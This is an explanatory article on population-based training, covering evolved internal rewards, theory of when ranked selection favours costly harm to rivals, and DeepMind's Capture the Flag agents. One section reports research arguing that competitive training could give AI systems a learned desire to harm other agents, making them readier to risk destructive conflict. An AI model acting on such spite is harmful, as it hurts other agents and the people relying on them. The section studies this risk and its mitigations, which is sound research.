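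A spare worker tests an agent's network by copying it, adopting the settings of the best agent in the next group, and training. Suppose worker X starts at 60% accuracy and worker Y at 55%. The program finds the point at which Y also reaches 60% and compares the two over the same number of steps from that level. If X's best score is then 70% and Y's is 73%, the agent that supplied Y's network gains 3 points of fitness and the agent that supplied X's loses 3. An agent's fitness is the sum of these differences over all its comparisons. Under this rule, a high learning rate that lowers the current score can survive if it produces networks that improve quickly later.

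On ImageNet, schedules from this method gave 76.5% accuracy, almost the same as the hand-made schedule. With 22 networks instead of 50, the method still reached 76.0%, four percentage points above ordinary PBT. It also learned faster and reached higher final scores than PBT and random search on two simulated bodies, though each method was run only three times.

The method assumes that if two networks have similar scores and settings, the one improving faster will end up better. That can be wrong if the faster one soon levels off. MF-PBT avoids this assumption by waiting for later results. It splits 32 agents into four groups that copy every 1, 10, 25 and 50 million steps. An agent in a fast group can copy both the network and the settings of a better agent from a slower group. An agent in a slow group can copy a better network from a fast group, but it takes its settings from the best agent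 in its own group. This keeps settings selected for short-term gains out of the slow groups. As the table shows, MF-PBT had the highest score on all five tasks at a billion steps, and it did less well when agents always copied settings along with networks.

*Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* did not test Faster Improvement Rate PBT, which has no public code, so it is unclear which of the two methods works better.

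Several other variants replace the random explore step with a statistical model that predicts which settings will raise the score. This makes the search more efficient, but it is still greedy. In *To be greedy, or not to be*, Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman (2025) showed that the theoretical guarantees for these variants are for approaching the results of the greedy schedule, whereas earlier papers had claimed they were for approaching those of the best schedule. They found no variant that performed best both when short-term gains help in the long run and when they do harm.

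The same researchers proposed restarts as a remedy in *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts* (2025). A run begins with a short interval between rounds and restarts with a longer one when progress stalls. At each restart, half the population gets new random networks, and the other half gets copies of good networks with their weights shrunk and noise added. Half the population also gets random settings. On eight tasks in image recognition and simulated movement, with a budget of eight full training runs, the method on average matched or beat five earlier versions of PBT.

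### Rewards that pay off late

Short intervals between rounds can eliminate a useful reward before it improves fitness. Suppose two agents in a maze start with identical networks and a score of 50. Agent E gets internal reward for picking up nearby apples, and agent L gets it for entering new rooms. Fitness is the number of apples collected in the whole maze.

| Intervals of training | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
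|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent E, nearby apples | 54 | 56 | 57 | 57 |
| Agent L, new rooms | 49 | 51 | 56 | 63 |

If the program compares L and E after one interval, L may copy E and lose its reward for exploring. If the program first compares them after four intervals, E may copy L instead. The ranking is accurate in both cases, but comparing after one interval is too early to show that L has the better reward.

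The exploit rule also affects whether L survives the wait. Suppose L beats 30% of the population in each of the first three rounds. Under truncation with a cutoff of 20%, it keeps its network and reward weights. In a binary tournament, its expected number of copies is multiplied by 0.6 each round, falling to 0.6³, or about 0.22, after three rounds. Truncation thus better protects a reward that makes an agent mediocre for a while, but it gives no protection if the agent falls into the bottom fifth.

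A lost reward is hard to recover through small changes. If the weight for entering new rooms has fallen to a tenth of its useful value, restoring it takes at least 13 increases of 20%, and the agents that carry it must avoid being replaced until then. Resampling, or a restart that gives some agents random settings, can restore it in one step.

The closest evidence for such a loss concerns the entropy cost, which acts much like a reward weight because it sets how much an agent gains from varied actions. According to *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, lowering the entropy cost often raises the score immediately but makes the agent less likely to find better solutions. A reward for exploration carries the same risk because it helps only after the agent has found something worth exploiting.

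## Theory: which rewards are favoured when fitness is relative

A reward for entering new rooms can help an agent collect more apples, even though only apples count towards its fitness. A reward for harming rivals could spread in the same way, by teaching skills that win matches. It could also spread because an agent ranked against its rivals gains when they lose. Separate theories explain these two routes, which work under different conditions.

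### Why the best reward can differ from fitness

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, defined the best reward for an agent in terms of fitness. Take a learning agent, a set of reward functions it could learn from, and a range of environments. An agent that learns from reward function r leads a life with some history h, and a fitness function F gives that history a score. The optimal reward function is then:

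r* = the r with the highest average F(h), over the environments and the lives the agent could lead in them

Under this definition, r* need not resemble F. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010) pointed out in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that r* can never do worse than fitness, because the set of reward functions includes fitness itself. Experiments can test whether it does better.

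One of the 2009 experiments put an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. These locations stayed fixed during each life but varied between lives. The agent could eat only when it was not thirsty, and after a drink it had a one-in-ten chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. A meal relieved hunger for one step. Fitness was the number of steps on which the agent was not hungry, so drinking did not directly increase it.

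The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which gave a value to every combination of hunger and thirst. The best one was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent was hungry almost all the time, so the top row mattered most. In that row, thirst reduced its reward by 0.04 per step. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalised thirst. The size of the penalty also mattered. Some reward functions kept the agent free of thirst far more of the time, but it did not eat often enough.

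An agent that learns only from meals has to discover that a drink many steps earlier made the meal possible. The learning algorithm would eventually learn this, but a life lasted only 75,000 steps, and a penalty for thirst gives the agent feedback sooner. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis) makes the general claim that well-designed internal rewards help agents with limited abilities. Liu, Singh and colleagues (2014) give the example of an agent that lacks the computing power to plan perfectly. A learner without such limits would gain nothing from a different reward, because it would already find the behaviour with the highest fitness.

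In another experiment, food appeared only in the second half of the agent's 20,000-step life. The best reward function encouraged the agent to open empty boxes during the first half, so the agent already knew how to get the food when it appeared. Singh and colleagues could find this reward function because they compared whole lives that started from scratch. PBT compares agents partway through training. Until food appeared, it would not have favoured agents that practised opening boxes, because every agent had a fitness of zero.

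A reward for tackling could help agents win at football, much as the thirst penalty helped them eat. Suppose fitness is the number of matches won, and agents learn slowly from match results alone. A small bonus for each tackle could then spread because agents that have it learn a useful skill sooner, even though tackles do not count towards fitness. As with thirst, too large a bonus would distract the agent from winning.

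The agents in these experiments lived alone, and their fitness was an absolute score, so they had nothing to gain from harming others.

### When costly harm pays

Suppose a population has N agents, and an agent's standing is its own score minus the average score of the other N − 1. The agent gives up c points to take b points from one randomly chosen rival. Its own score falls by c and the others' average falls by b/(N − 1), so its standing changes by:

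b/(N − 1) − c

The act is therefore favoured only if b is greater than (N − 1)c. In a population of 30, the harm must be more than 29 times the actor's own loss. In one social dilemma that researchers have used with evolved rewards, a tagged player loses 50 points. With 30 agents, tagging would meet the condition only if the tagger lost less than about 1.7 points by doing it.

The condition is strict because most of the benefit goes to bystanders. If an agent in a population of 30 gives up 1 point to lower a rival's score by 20, its standing falls by 0.31, while that of each of the 28 bystanders rises by 0.72. Harming every rival in turn doesn't help the actor either, because the points it gives up increase as fast as the harm.

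If the program compares the agent only with the rival it harmed, the harm is favoured whenever the rival's loss, b, exceeds the agent's own loss, c. Such a comparison can occur when two agents play a match and one then copies the other, or when an agent can recognise its closest competitor. The same condition applies in a population of any size if the agent loses c only once and every rival loses b.

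The idea goes back to the biologist W. D. Hamilton. In 1970, he suggested measuring how closely two animals are related against the average for the whole population, including the animal that acts. Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020), in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, show what follows from this. On Hamilton's measure, an animal's relatedness to a random other member is −1/(N − 1). It is negative because the animal is more like itself than like anyone else. Hamilton's rule says that selection favours an act when

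−C + RB > 0

where C is the cost to the actor, B is the benefit to the recipient and R is their relatedness. If the recipient loses b, then B is −b, and the rule again gives b > (N − 1)c.

Schaffer (1988) reached a similar result in game theory. In a finite population, a strategy is stable only if no newcomer with a different strategy can do better than the residents. A newcomer can do better by lowering the residents' payoffs, so the stable strategy is the one that gives a player the largest lead over the others, which may not be the one with the highest payoff.

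Vega-Redondo (1997) applied the idea to firms that copy whichever firm makes the most profit. Suppose two firms sell the same product, and each unit earns a profit of 120 minus the two firms' total output. If both produce 40 units, each unit earns 40 and each firm makes 1,600. If firm A then raises its output to 50, the profit on each unit falls to 30, so A makes 1,500 and firm B makes 1,200. A earns 100 less than before, but B earns 400 less, so A is now the more profitable firm and B copies it. With both producing 50, each makes 1,000.

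As long as each unit sells at a profit, the firm that sells more earns more, so firms that copy the leader keep raising output until profits reach zero. A larger market doesn't prevent this, because a lower price hurts every competitor at once.

### Harm near a cut-off

Ranking can reward harm that fails the test based on averages. Suppose ten agents score 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, and the program overwrites the bottom two. The agent on 2 is about to lose its network. It pays 0.5 points to take 2 points from the agent on 3, and the scores become:

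1, 1, 1.5, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10

The program now overwrites the two agents that score 1, and the actor survives with 1.5. The total score has fallen from 55 to 52.5. The test based on averages would have required harm of more than 9 × 0.5 = 4.5 points, and the actor is now further below the average of the others than before. It still survives because the program selects only by rank.

The agent on 8 could use the same trick on the agent on 9 to join the top two and become a donor. The agent on 5 could overtake the agent on 6 but would gain no copies, because the truncation thresholds are near the ends of the ranking.

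If the agent on 2 harms a rival chosen at random, it escapes only one time in nine. That may still be worthwhile if the agent would otherwise certainly lose its network. However, a reward weight affects an agent's behaviour at every rank. Unless agents can see the scores, those in the middle will also put themselves at a disadvantage by doing harm that brings them no copies. Whether the weight spreads depends on the average result across all the agents that carry it.

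Pairwise selection has no fixed cut-off. Suppose scores are evenly spread, with one agent per point on average. An agent that lowers its own score by c falls behind c rivals on average. If it lowers a random rival's score by b, that rival drops from above the agent to below it with probability b/(N − 1). On average, the agent gains places only if b exceeds (N − 1)c, the same condition as before.

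Contests between human programmers create similar incentives. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld discusses tournaments where people submit strategies for games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. If prizes depend on rank, an entrant gains by taking 100 points from an opponent when this is undetectable and doesn't lower the entrant's own score, and would even give up a little of that score to do it. Oesterheld expects the incentive to weaken as more people enter, because a random opponent is less likely to be a close rival. But if only two entrants can realistically win and they can recognise each other, their matches become effectively zero-sum. He suspects that the problem is minor in simple Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments, which offer few ways to hurt an opponent without giving up many points.

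### Selfish harm or spite?

Biologists disagree about whether to call such harm spite. Patel and colleagues argue that it is usually selfish, because the actor also benefits when the harm weakens competition.

Suppose ten animals compete for a fixed number of places in the next generation. One gives up 1 unit of offspring to reduce another's offspring by 12 units. This frees 13 places, which all ten animals share equally, so each gains 1.3. The actor ends 0.3 ahead and the victim 10.7 behind. The act therefore increases the actor's lifetime number of surviving offspring, although it looks spiteful if only the initial loss is counted.

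The share that returns to the actor is (b + c)/N, which exceeds c exactly when b exceeds (N − 1)c. Relatedness therefore isn't needed to explain harm to random rivals. On this view, Hamilton's negative relatedness counts part of the actor's own gain as if it came through other animals. Real spite requires an actor to target less closely related rivals, so that its closer relatives benefit from the reduced competition. Patel and colleagues cite male fig wasps, which fight over females inside a fig. The fighting increases sharply when there are fewer males, as expected if each winner then gets a larger share of the benefit.

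Krupp (2013) defends the other usage, which classifies an act by its immediate effects. An act that immediately harms both the actor and others would then count as spite even if the actor later benefits. Smead and Forber (2012) also treated harm to random individuals in small populations as spite.

Their later model, from 2014, shows that the choice of name doesn't change the prediction. As *Exploring an Evolutionary Paradox* explains, each individual in the model either gives its partner a benefit or pays a cost a to withhold it. A partner that receives the benefit gets b, and one that does not gets 1, so withholding it costs the partner b − 1. Selection favours those who withhold when:

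b − 1 > a(N − 1)

This is the same condition as before, with b − 1 as the harm and a as the cost. Forber and Smead call the behaviour spiteful, while Patel and colleagues would call it selfish, but both would expect it to spread in the same populations.

*Exploring an Evolutionary Paradox* also adds an extra cost to the model when harmful individuals meet each other, such as injuries from a fight. With 100 individuals, a benefit of 14, a cost of withholding of 0.1 and an extra cost of 0.1, selection favours withholding only while fewer than 32 individuals do it. Harmful behaviour can therefore spread while it is rare and stop before it takes over.

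Forber and Smead also found that when the benefits of cooperation are large, the fitness lost by withholding becomes small relative to total fitness, so chance has more influence over which behaviour spreads. This effect may not carry over to PBT, because ranking depends only on the order of the scores. A lead of 0.1 earns the higher rank whether the scores are near 10 or near 1,000, provided luck doesn't outweigh it.

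Patel and colleagues' usage is helpful for PBT because it separates two ways in which a reward for harm could spread. In the first, an agent benefits itself by harming rivals, because it is then copied more often. In the second, agents A and B are copies of the same donor and share its reward weights. A could ruin its own chances of being copied by harming B's closest rival, but this would help B spread the weights they share. That would be spite in the strict sense, and it would require A to recognise its relatives or otherwise direct its harm at unrelated agents.

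### Evolving a taste for rivals' losses

The indirect evolutionary approach in economics also separates what agents want from what determines their selection. Agents choose whatever best satisfies their preferences, and selection then acts on those preferences according to the payoffs they lead to. In PBT, internal reward corresponds to preferences and fitness to payoffs. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021) describes several kinds of social preference that economists study, including "competitive preferences", the desire to have the highest payoff in one's group.

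The two firms from the earlier example show how such a preference can spread. Suppose A wants the largest possible lead over B, and so values a loss to B as much as an equal gain of its own. A then does best by producing 60 units, whatever B does.

| | A's output | B's output | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both want profit | 40 | 40 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| A wants a lead and B adapts | 60 | 30 | 1,800 | 900 |
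| A wants a lead and B does not adapt | 60 | 40 | 1,200 | 800 |
| Both want a lead | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 |

If B adapts, it cuts its own output because A will not back down, and A earns more than it would by pursuing profit directly. In this case, even selection on absolute score would favour A's preference.

Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, describe this as a commitment device, because the preference makes a threat credible. They cite models by Possajennikov and by Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel in which such preferences evolve. The models rely on strategic substitution, where one side gains less from pushing harder when the other side pushes harder. In the game of Chicken, for example, a driver who expects the other to keep going has less reason to keep going too.

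If B doesn't adapt, A earns 1,200 instead of 1,600. Selection on absolute score would then remove the preference, but selection by rank between the two firms would still favour it, because B earns only 800. Macé and colleagues also cite a model by Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in which selection does not favour preferences about others' payoffs if agents cannot observe one another's preferences. The model has a very large population, so the harm one agent does to another barely affects the average. Its result does not rule out such preferences in a small population under selection by rank.

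When each firm tries to maximise its profit lead over the other, neither makes any profit. If A went back to pursuing its own profit, it would produce 30 and earn 900, while B would earn 1,800. Selection on absolute score would favour this change, but selection on rank would work against it because A would fall behind B. A preference for rivals' losses can therefore persist under ranking even after it has made everyone worse off.

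In PBT, agents can adapt to one another by learning from the behaviour they meet, without seeing one another's reward weights. But an agent that plays many opponents it can't identify will mostly learn to handle typical ones. A rare agent with an unusual reward would probably benefit little from commitment, because its opponents would meet it too seldom to adapt to it.

The results change again when agents can choose their partners. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) compared selfish preferences with a preference for the highest joint payoff, and neither came to dominate in every game. In PBT, the training program usually assigns opponents, so agents cannot avoid a harmful rival.

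In all these cases, agents gain from being rewarded when their rivals lose. But an agent rewarded only for winning will also learn to tackle if tackling helps it win. Another agent might learn to tackle from a direct reward for tackling. If every useful tackle is rewarded and every tackle helps, the two agents can play the same way, and selection then cannot favour one over the other.

A fixed reward for tackling can spread even if tackling is sometimes a mistake. Suppose tackling raises an agent's chance of winning by 2 percentage points in nine situations out of ten and lowers it by 3 points in the tenth. An agent that always tackles gains 1.5 points on average, so selection can favour the reward. As a by-product, the agent may also tackle in the tenth situation, harming its opponent even though this makes it less likely to win. A reward that distinguished the situations would work better,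 but a single weight cannot do that.

Such a reward would be less useful to agents that learn better, since they can learn when to tackle from victories alone. Selection would then stop maintaining the bonus, but would remove it only if the unnecessary tackles made agents lose matches.

### Could relative selection make AI systems spiteful?

Macé and colleagues at the Center on Long-Term Risk argue that competitive training could produce AI systems that want to harm others. They define spite as an intrinsic desire to frustrate other agents' preferences, at least under some conditions. Because this definition is about motives, it covers agents that biologists would call selfish. They worry that a system with such a desire would find conflict less bad and victory more rewarding, and so be more willing to risk a destructive conflict instead of settling.

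They suggest the desire could arise as a commitment device or as a direct stand-in for success. If training selects the agent with the highest score, an agent improves its chances by lowering any other agent's score. They also consider systems that learn the desire from human examples of revenge, and systems that extend useful punishment to cases where it no longer serves a purpose.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) similarly argues that human evolution may have favoured vengefulness, aggression and spite towards outsiders, and that training could favour similar traits if it selects agents on their performance relative to others. The report lists Jaderberg and colleagues' 2019 work among development methods directly inspired by evolution.

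Selection by rank gives no advantage to harming rivals when agents cannot affect one another's scores. In a large population, an agent that lowers its own score to harm a random rival benefits only if its loss is very small relative to the damage it does. Selection is more likely to favour harm in small groups, near a cut-off, between recognisable rivals, or where one act harms every competitor. For a reward for harming rivals to evolve, agents must also pass on something that can encode it, such as a reward weight for a rival's losses.

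In the discussion of *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, one reader raised a related objection, that the comparison with human evolution is relevant but holds only if training includes a phase of competition between agents, which language-model training then lacked. Language models have since been trained with PBT, but that doesn't by itself introduce such competition. In the 2026 experiments by Xu and colleagues, the models were ranked against one another, but each worked on its own tasks.

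Another reader pointed out that spitefulness in people correlates strongly with other hostile traits, including psychopathy (0.74), and suggested that the same might hold for AI systems. This is weak evidence about PBT, because the explore step changes each reward weight separately. Two hostile rewards might still spread together if the same successful agent had both.

An experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024), described in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, suggests that outcomes depend on the starting agents as well as on selection. Populations of language models played a repeated social dilemma, and later generations could inherit successful strategies. Populations of Claude kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time. GPT-4 started at around 70% and declined, while Gemini often fell below 60%. The experiment measured cooperation rather than willingness to accept a loss in order to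 harm others, and it did not compare relative with absolute selection. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* lists that comparison among largely unanswered questions.

It is also unclear whether a preference for harm would persist after the training that produced it. Macé and colleagues focus on preferences because agents tend to preserve what they value, but they are not confident that developers could shape the final goals of a system whose training had otherwise gone wrong. They also think spite is hard to test for, since an agent that punishes cheating may be deterring it rather than enjoying the harm. Making a system less spiteful could also encourage others to exploit it, though Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small.

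They propose selecting agents on absolute performance. In the two-firm example, this would remove A's desire for a lead if B does not adapt, but would favour that desire if B adapts. They therefore also suggest removing games with strategic substitution from training and giving agents some reward for benefiting others.

Oesterheld offers a way to keep the ranking but remove the incentive to hurt opponents. A tournament can split its entrants into two groups, match each entrant only with members of the other group, and rank each entrant only against its own group. Hurting an opponent then cannot improve an entrant's rank unless it also raises the entrant's own score. PBT could do the same by letting agents copy only from their own group. But each agent would then face about half as many different opponents, so its score would measure skill less reliably.

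The split would make little difference in a zero-sum game such as Capture the Flag, where obstructing opponents helps a team win regardless of how the program ranks its players.

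## The Capture the Flag experiment

In Capture the Flag, two teams each try to carry the other's flag back to their own base, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. Jaderberg and colleagues trained agents in two-against-two games in a modified version of Quake III Arena, a first-person shooter from 1999. They toned down the violent visuals but kept the rules.

A player picks up the opposing flag by touching it and scores by carrying it to their own flag. The capture counts only if the player's own flag is at its base, so a team that neglects its defence may be unable to score. Players can also tag opponents. A tagged player drops any flag they are carrying and, after a delay, reappears at their own base. A dropped flag returns to its base immediately if a player from its own team touches it, but an opponent who touches it picks it up and can still capture it.

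Players harm opponents by tagging them. A tag scores nothing by itself, but it can save a flag or remove a defender for a few seconds.

The program picks a random map for each game, either an indoor maze of rooms and corridors or a hilly outdoor landscape with rocks and cacti, so agents can't rely on memorised routes. Fifteen times a second, an agent receives an 84 × 84 pixel image from its own viewpoint and chooses one of 540 combinations of turning, moving, jumping and tagging. It isn't shown the map's layout and has no private channel to its teammate.

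DeepMind called the agents For The Win, or FTW. Thirty of them trained together, and each played about 450,000 games, which would take a person more than four years of continuous play. Each game has four agents, so the population played roughly 3.4 million games, with 1,920 running at any time.

The full agent's network has a memory and two linked parts, one that updates at every step and one that updates once every several steps. The slow part predicts what the fast part will do next, which helps the agent use its memory and act consistently from moment to moment.

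### The two objectives

The fast loop trains agent p's policy πₚ, while the slow loop adjusts its reward weights wₚ and its other hyperparameters φₚ. In full, the two objectives are:

- Inner objective, for the policy: J_inner(πₚ | wₚ) = E[ Σ γᵗ wₚ(ρₚ,ₜ) ]
- Outer objective, for the rewards and hyperparameters: J_outer(wₚ, φₚ | π) = P(πₚ's team wins)

The function w turns game points into internal reward, r = w(ρ). E is the average over random maps and the agent's teammates and opponents. In the outer objective, π without a subscript is the whole population. The probability of winning is also an average over maps and other players, and a draw counts as a win with probability 1/2.

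Both quantities, and not only the chance of winning, therefore depend on how well the other 29 agents play.

The inner objective needs frequent rewards because of the discount factor, which was 0.99. Agents act 15 times a second, so a reward one second ahead counts for 86% of its full value, one ten seconds ahead for 22%, and one a minute ahead for about 0.01%. An agent rewarded only for the final result would have almost nothing to learn from until the last half-minute of the game.

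### Thirteen events

The game registers 13 kinds of event that can give an agent internal reward. The researchers fixed in advance whether each event's reward was positive or negative, so only its size could evolve. The last column gives Quake III Arena's default points, which the researchers used as hand-made reward weights in their comparisons.

| Event, from the agent's point of view | Fixed sign | Default Quake points |
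|---|---|---|
| An opponent tags me while I have the flag | − | 0 |
| An opponent tags me while I don't have the flag | − | 0 |
| I capture the flag | + | 6 |
| I pick up the flag | + | 1 |
| I return the flag | + | 1 |
| My teammate captures the flag | + | 5 |
| My teammate picks up the flag | + | 0 |
| My teammate returns the flag | + | 0 |
| I tag an opponent who has the flag | + | 2 |
| I tag an opponent who doesn't have the flag | + | 1 |
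| The opponents capture the flag | − | 0 |
| The opponents pick up the flag | − | 0 |
| The opponents return the flag | − | 0 |

The default points reward only six of the 13 events and contain no penalties. Suppose an agent tags the opponent who is carrying its flag, returns the flag, and then sees its teammate score. Under the default points, the agent gets 2 + 1 + 5 = 8, and the tagged opponent gets 0. If every event instead had a weight of 1 with its fixed sign, the agent would get +3 and the opponent −3. The opponent would then have a direct reason to learn to avoid being tagged.

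Two of the 13 events reward an agent for tagging, and three penalise it for what the opponents achieve, even if the agent is on the other side of the map. The penalties come closest to a preference for rivals' losses, because they make an agent worse off whenever its opponents do well. All five were in place from the start, so the experiment can show how large such rewards become under selection, but not whether selection would introduce them into a population that had none.

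An agent's network receives the image and the reward that the agent's own table assigns to the events. It doesn't receive the events themselves, so it has to learn from experience what earned the reward.

### How the reward weights start and change

At the start of training, each agent's weight for event i is:

wᵢ = sign of event i × ε, with ε drawn from LogUniform(0.1, 10)

A log-uniform draw is as likely to fall between 0.1 and 1 as between 1 and 10, so the starting values include small weights as often as large ones.

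The preprint's formula doesn't make clear whether an agent draws ε once or separately for each event. With one draw, all 13 of an agent's weights would start at the same size, and agents would differ only in the overall strength of their rewards. Any difference between the weight for tagging and the weight for capturing would have to come from later mutations. With separate draws, two weights in the same agent would differ by more than a factor of ten about a quarter of the time. The population would start with 30 very different reward tables, and selection could act on those differences from the beginning. Separate draws seem the more natural design for evolving rewards.

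After an agent copies another, each inherited value has a 5% chance of changing by 20%, up or down. This alters far fewer values than the 2017 explore step, which changed every setting each time. If the program decides separately for each of the 13 reward weights, about half of all copies inherit the donor's weights unchanged. Any given weight rises in only one copy in forty, and doubling it takes four rises. Over a line of descent with 100 copies, a weight would rise two or three times by chance and fall as often.

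The agent then plays 1,000 games before its settings can change again, so each agent's settings can change at most about 450 times over a whole run.

PBT also tuned eight other settings, including the learning rate, the entropy cost and the interval at which the slow part of the network updates. The program draws a new whole number of steps for that interval instead of perturbing it by 20%. A reward weight could spread because it was copied along with a good value for any of these settings, even if the weight itself didn't help.

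### The rule for copying

The copying rule is a form of pairwise selection. At intervals, the program samples one rival for an agent and uses Elo ratings to estimate which would win if a team of copies of the agent played a team of copies of the rival.

Elo ratings were designed for one player against one, so Jaderberg and colleagues added up the ratings of a team's members:

P(blue beats red) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(B − R)/400))

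B is the sum of the blue players' ratings and R the sum of the red players'. If both blue players are copies of one agent and both red players are copies of another, then B − R is twice the difference between the two agents' ratings. Call that difference d. The threshold for copying is a 70% chance of winning, which gives:

1. 0.7 = 1 / (1 + 10^(−2d/400))
2. 10^(2d/400) = 0.7/0.3 ≈ 2.33
3. 2d = 400 × log₁₀(2.33) ≈ 147
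4. d ≈ 74

An agent therefore needs a lead of about 74 rating points to reach the threshold. In a one-on-one game, the same lead would give it only a 60% chance of winning, because the rating difference between the two sides would be half as large.

The preprint describes the threshold ambiguously, with the losing agent copying the better one if an agent's estimated chance of winning is "less than 70%". The more sensible reading is that an agent copies a rival only if the rival would win at least 70% of the time. On this reading, the threshold serves the same purpose as the 2017 t-test, which is to prevent copying based on a small lead.

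Taken literally, the rule works differently. An agent with a 45% chance of winning is below the 70% threshold, so it copies its rival even though the two are almost equal. Any agent paired with a better rival would copy it, as in a binary tournament. The threshold would prevent copying only when the agent was already much stronger than its rival, which is an odd case to exclude.

Whether a binary tournament uses the 70% threshold matters most when the agents are close in skill. Suppose the population's ratings follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 74 points. One round would raise the average by about 42 points without the threshold and about 33 with it. If the standard deviation shrinks to 37 points, the gains fall to 21 and 8 points. With the threshold, selection almost stops once the agents are similar, so small differences between their rewards have little effect on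 which agents survive.

On either reading, the rule doesn't use an agent's rank among the 30, unlike truncation selection. With a real threshold, the worst agent can keep its network indefinitely if it is never more than 74 points behind the rivals drawn for comparison. A mid-ranked agent can lose its network if the rival drawn is 100 points ahead.

### What the ratings measure

Adding up ratings assumes that a player contributes the same amount to any team. Two copies of an agent that tends to wait in the opponents' base might make a poor pair, because neither defends, but the formula would not account for this. All four players in a training game are different agents, so the population never plays the match that decides who copies whom.

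A single rating also can't show that agent A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Suppose copying fills the population with descendants of B. A then wins more of its games and its rating rises, although it plays as before. Selection can therefore favour rewards that help an agent learn to beat whichever style is common at the time, and these may not be the rewards that produce the best player in general.

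Matchmaking affects the results as well. For each game, the program picks one agent at random and then three others, with a preference for agents of similar skill. The chance of picking a given agent is proportional to:

exp(−(P − 0.5)² / (2σ²)), with σ = 1/6

P is the predicted chance that the first agent beats the other. The program favors evenly matched opponents because agents learn more when the result is uncertain. An opponent that the first agent would beat 70% of the time is about half as likely to be chosen as an equally good one, and an opponent it would beat 90% of the time is about one-eighteenth as likely.

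Under this matchmaking, a good agent mostly plays other good agents, so its share of wins is a poor measure of its skill. The ratings correct for this by accounting for who was playing. The outer objective, as written, is the chance of winning under this matchmaking, but the copying rule uses the predicted result of a match between two teams, each made up of copies of one agent. These two quantities differ, though they should usually agree on which of two agents is better.

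The program then assigns the four players to the two teams at random, so an agent's teammate in one game may be its opponent in the next. Teammates are also rivals in copying, but they share the result of each game, which removes the advantage an agent could otherwise gain by lowering its teammate's rating. If an agent sabotages its teammate and the team loses, its own rating falls as much as the teammate's, and the two opponents gain. Such sabotage fails even the easier test for a comparison between two agents, which requires the victim to lose more than the actor.

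### Did evolving the rewards help?

Jaderberg and colleagues trained several reduced versions of the agent to find out which parts mattered. They also tested most of them, without further training, on fetch, a version of Capture the Flag with no opponents. Two copies of the same agent had to collect as many flags as they could on maps they had never seen. The flag counts are averages over ten thousand matches in all.

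| Version | Trained with | Rewards | Flags per match in fetch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play on wins | Copies of itself | Match result only | no figure |
| Self-play with default points | Copies of itself | Default Quake points | 9 |
| PBT with default points | Population of 30 | Default Quake points | 14 |
| PBT with evolved rewards | Population of 30 | Evolved weights for 13 events | 23 |
| Full FTW agent | Population of 30 | Evolved weights for 13 events | 37 |
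| Scripted Quake bots | No training | None | 14 |

In self-play with a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, the agent's rating stayed at about 500, close to that of an agent acting at random, according to the post that Jaderberg and colleagues published in 2019. Self-play with the game's default points as the reward produced a competent player that levelled off below strong human players. The full FTW agent passed the average human after about 100,000 games and strong humans after about 180,000.

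Comparing PBT with default points to PBT with evolved rewards shows the effect of evolving the rewards. Both versions used the same simpler network, without the slow part, and the same matchmaking and copying rule. Evolving the rewards raised the count from 14 flags to 23, an increase of 64%.

The fetch result is useful because the agents have no opponents, so the number of flags is an absolute score that tagging can't raise. Selection during training depended only on how agents did against one another, but the population with evolved rewards also became better at finding flags and bringing them home. The researchers treated the count as a measure of how well two agents cooperate while navigating.

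The comparison changes more than one thing, however. The default points reward six events and penalise none, while the evolved tables start with a value for all 13. Some of the gain may come from the larger set of events, and would have appeared even if each agent had kept its starting weights. The experiment didn't include a population with fixed weights for all 13 events, which would have settled this. The ten thousand matches remove the luck of individual games, but they don't show how much the result would vary if the researchers retrained each population from scratch.

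Adding the slow part of the network raised the count by another 14 flags, from 23 to 37, more than the 9 gained by evolving the rewards.

Jaderberg and colleagues also trained agents directly on fetch, with a reward of 1 for picking up a flag and 1 for capturing it. The full agent collected 44 flags, and the version without the slow part collected 30. Each collected seven more flags than the same network trained on Capture the Flag with evolved rewards. This is unsurprising, since those rewards evolved in a game with opponents, where an agent also has to defend its flag and avoid tags. Even without practising fetch, the full agent trained on Capture the Flag collected 84% as many flags as the one trained on fetch.

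### Agents against people

In 2018, attention focused mainly on whether the agents could beat people. *Human-level performance in 3D multiplayer games with population-based reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019), the version published in *Science*, bases its claim of human-level play on a tournament.

Forty people who had played first-person games before took part in five groups of eight. Each played two practice games against scripted bots and then seven games in random teams with other people, full FTW agents and FTW agents without the slow part. The players could not talk to one another, and the researchers did not tell them which type of agent they were playing with.

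Synced (2019), a technology news site, gives the ratings as 1,600 for the agents, 1,300 for strong human players and 1,050 for average ones. By the team formula, two strong humans would beat two FTW agents about 3% of the time. In the tournament, no pair of humans beat a pair of agents, and human pairs captured 16 fewer flags per game on average. A human with an agent as a teammate beat two agents in about 5% of games. The ratings imply 15% for a strong player in such a team and 4% for an average one, so 5% is about what a mix of strong and average players should achieve. This agreement is not an independent check, because the ratings come from the same tournaments.

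The "strong" group was only eight people, the best-performing 20% of the participants, and the researchers picked them by their results in those same games. Some of the eight were probably lucky as well as good, which would make the group's rating too high and the agents' lead over it too small.

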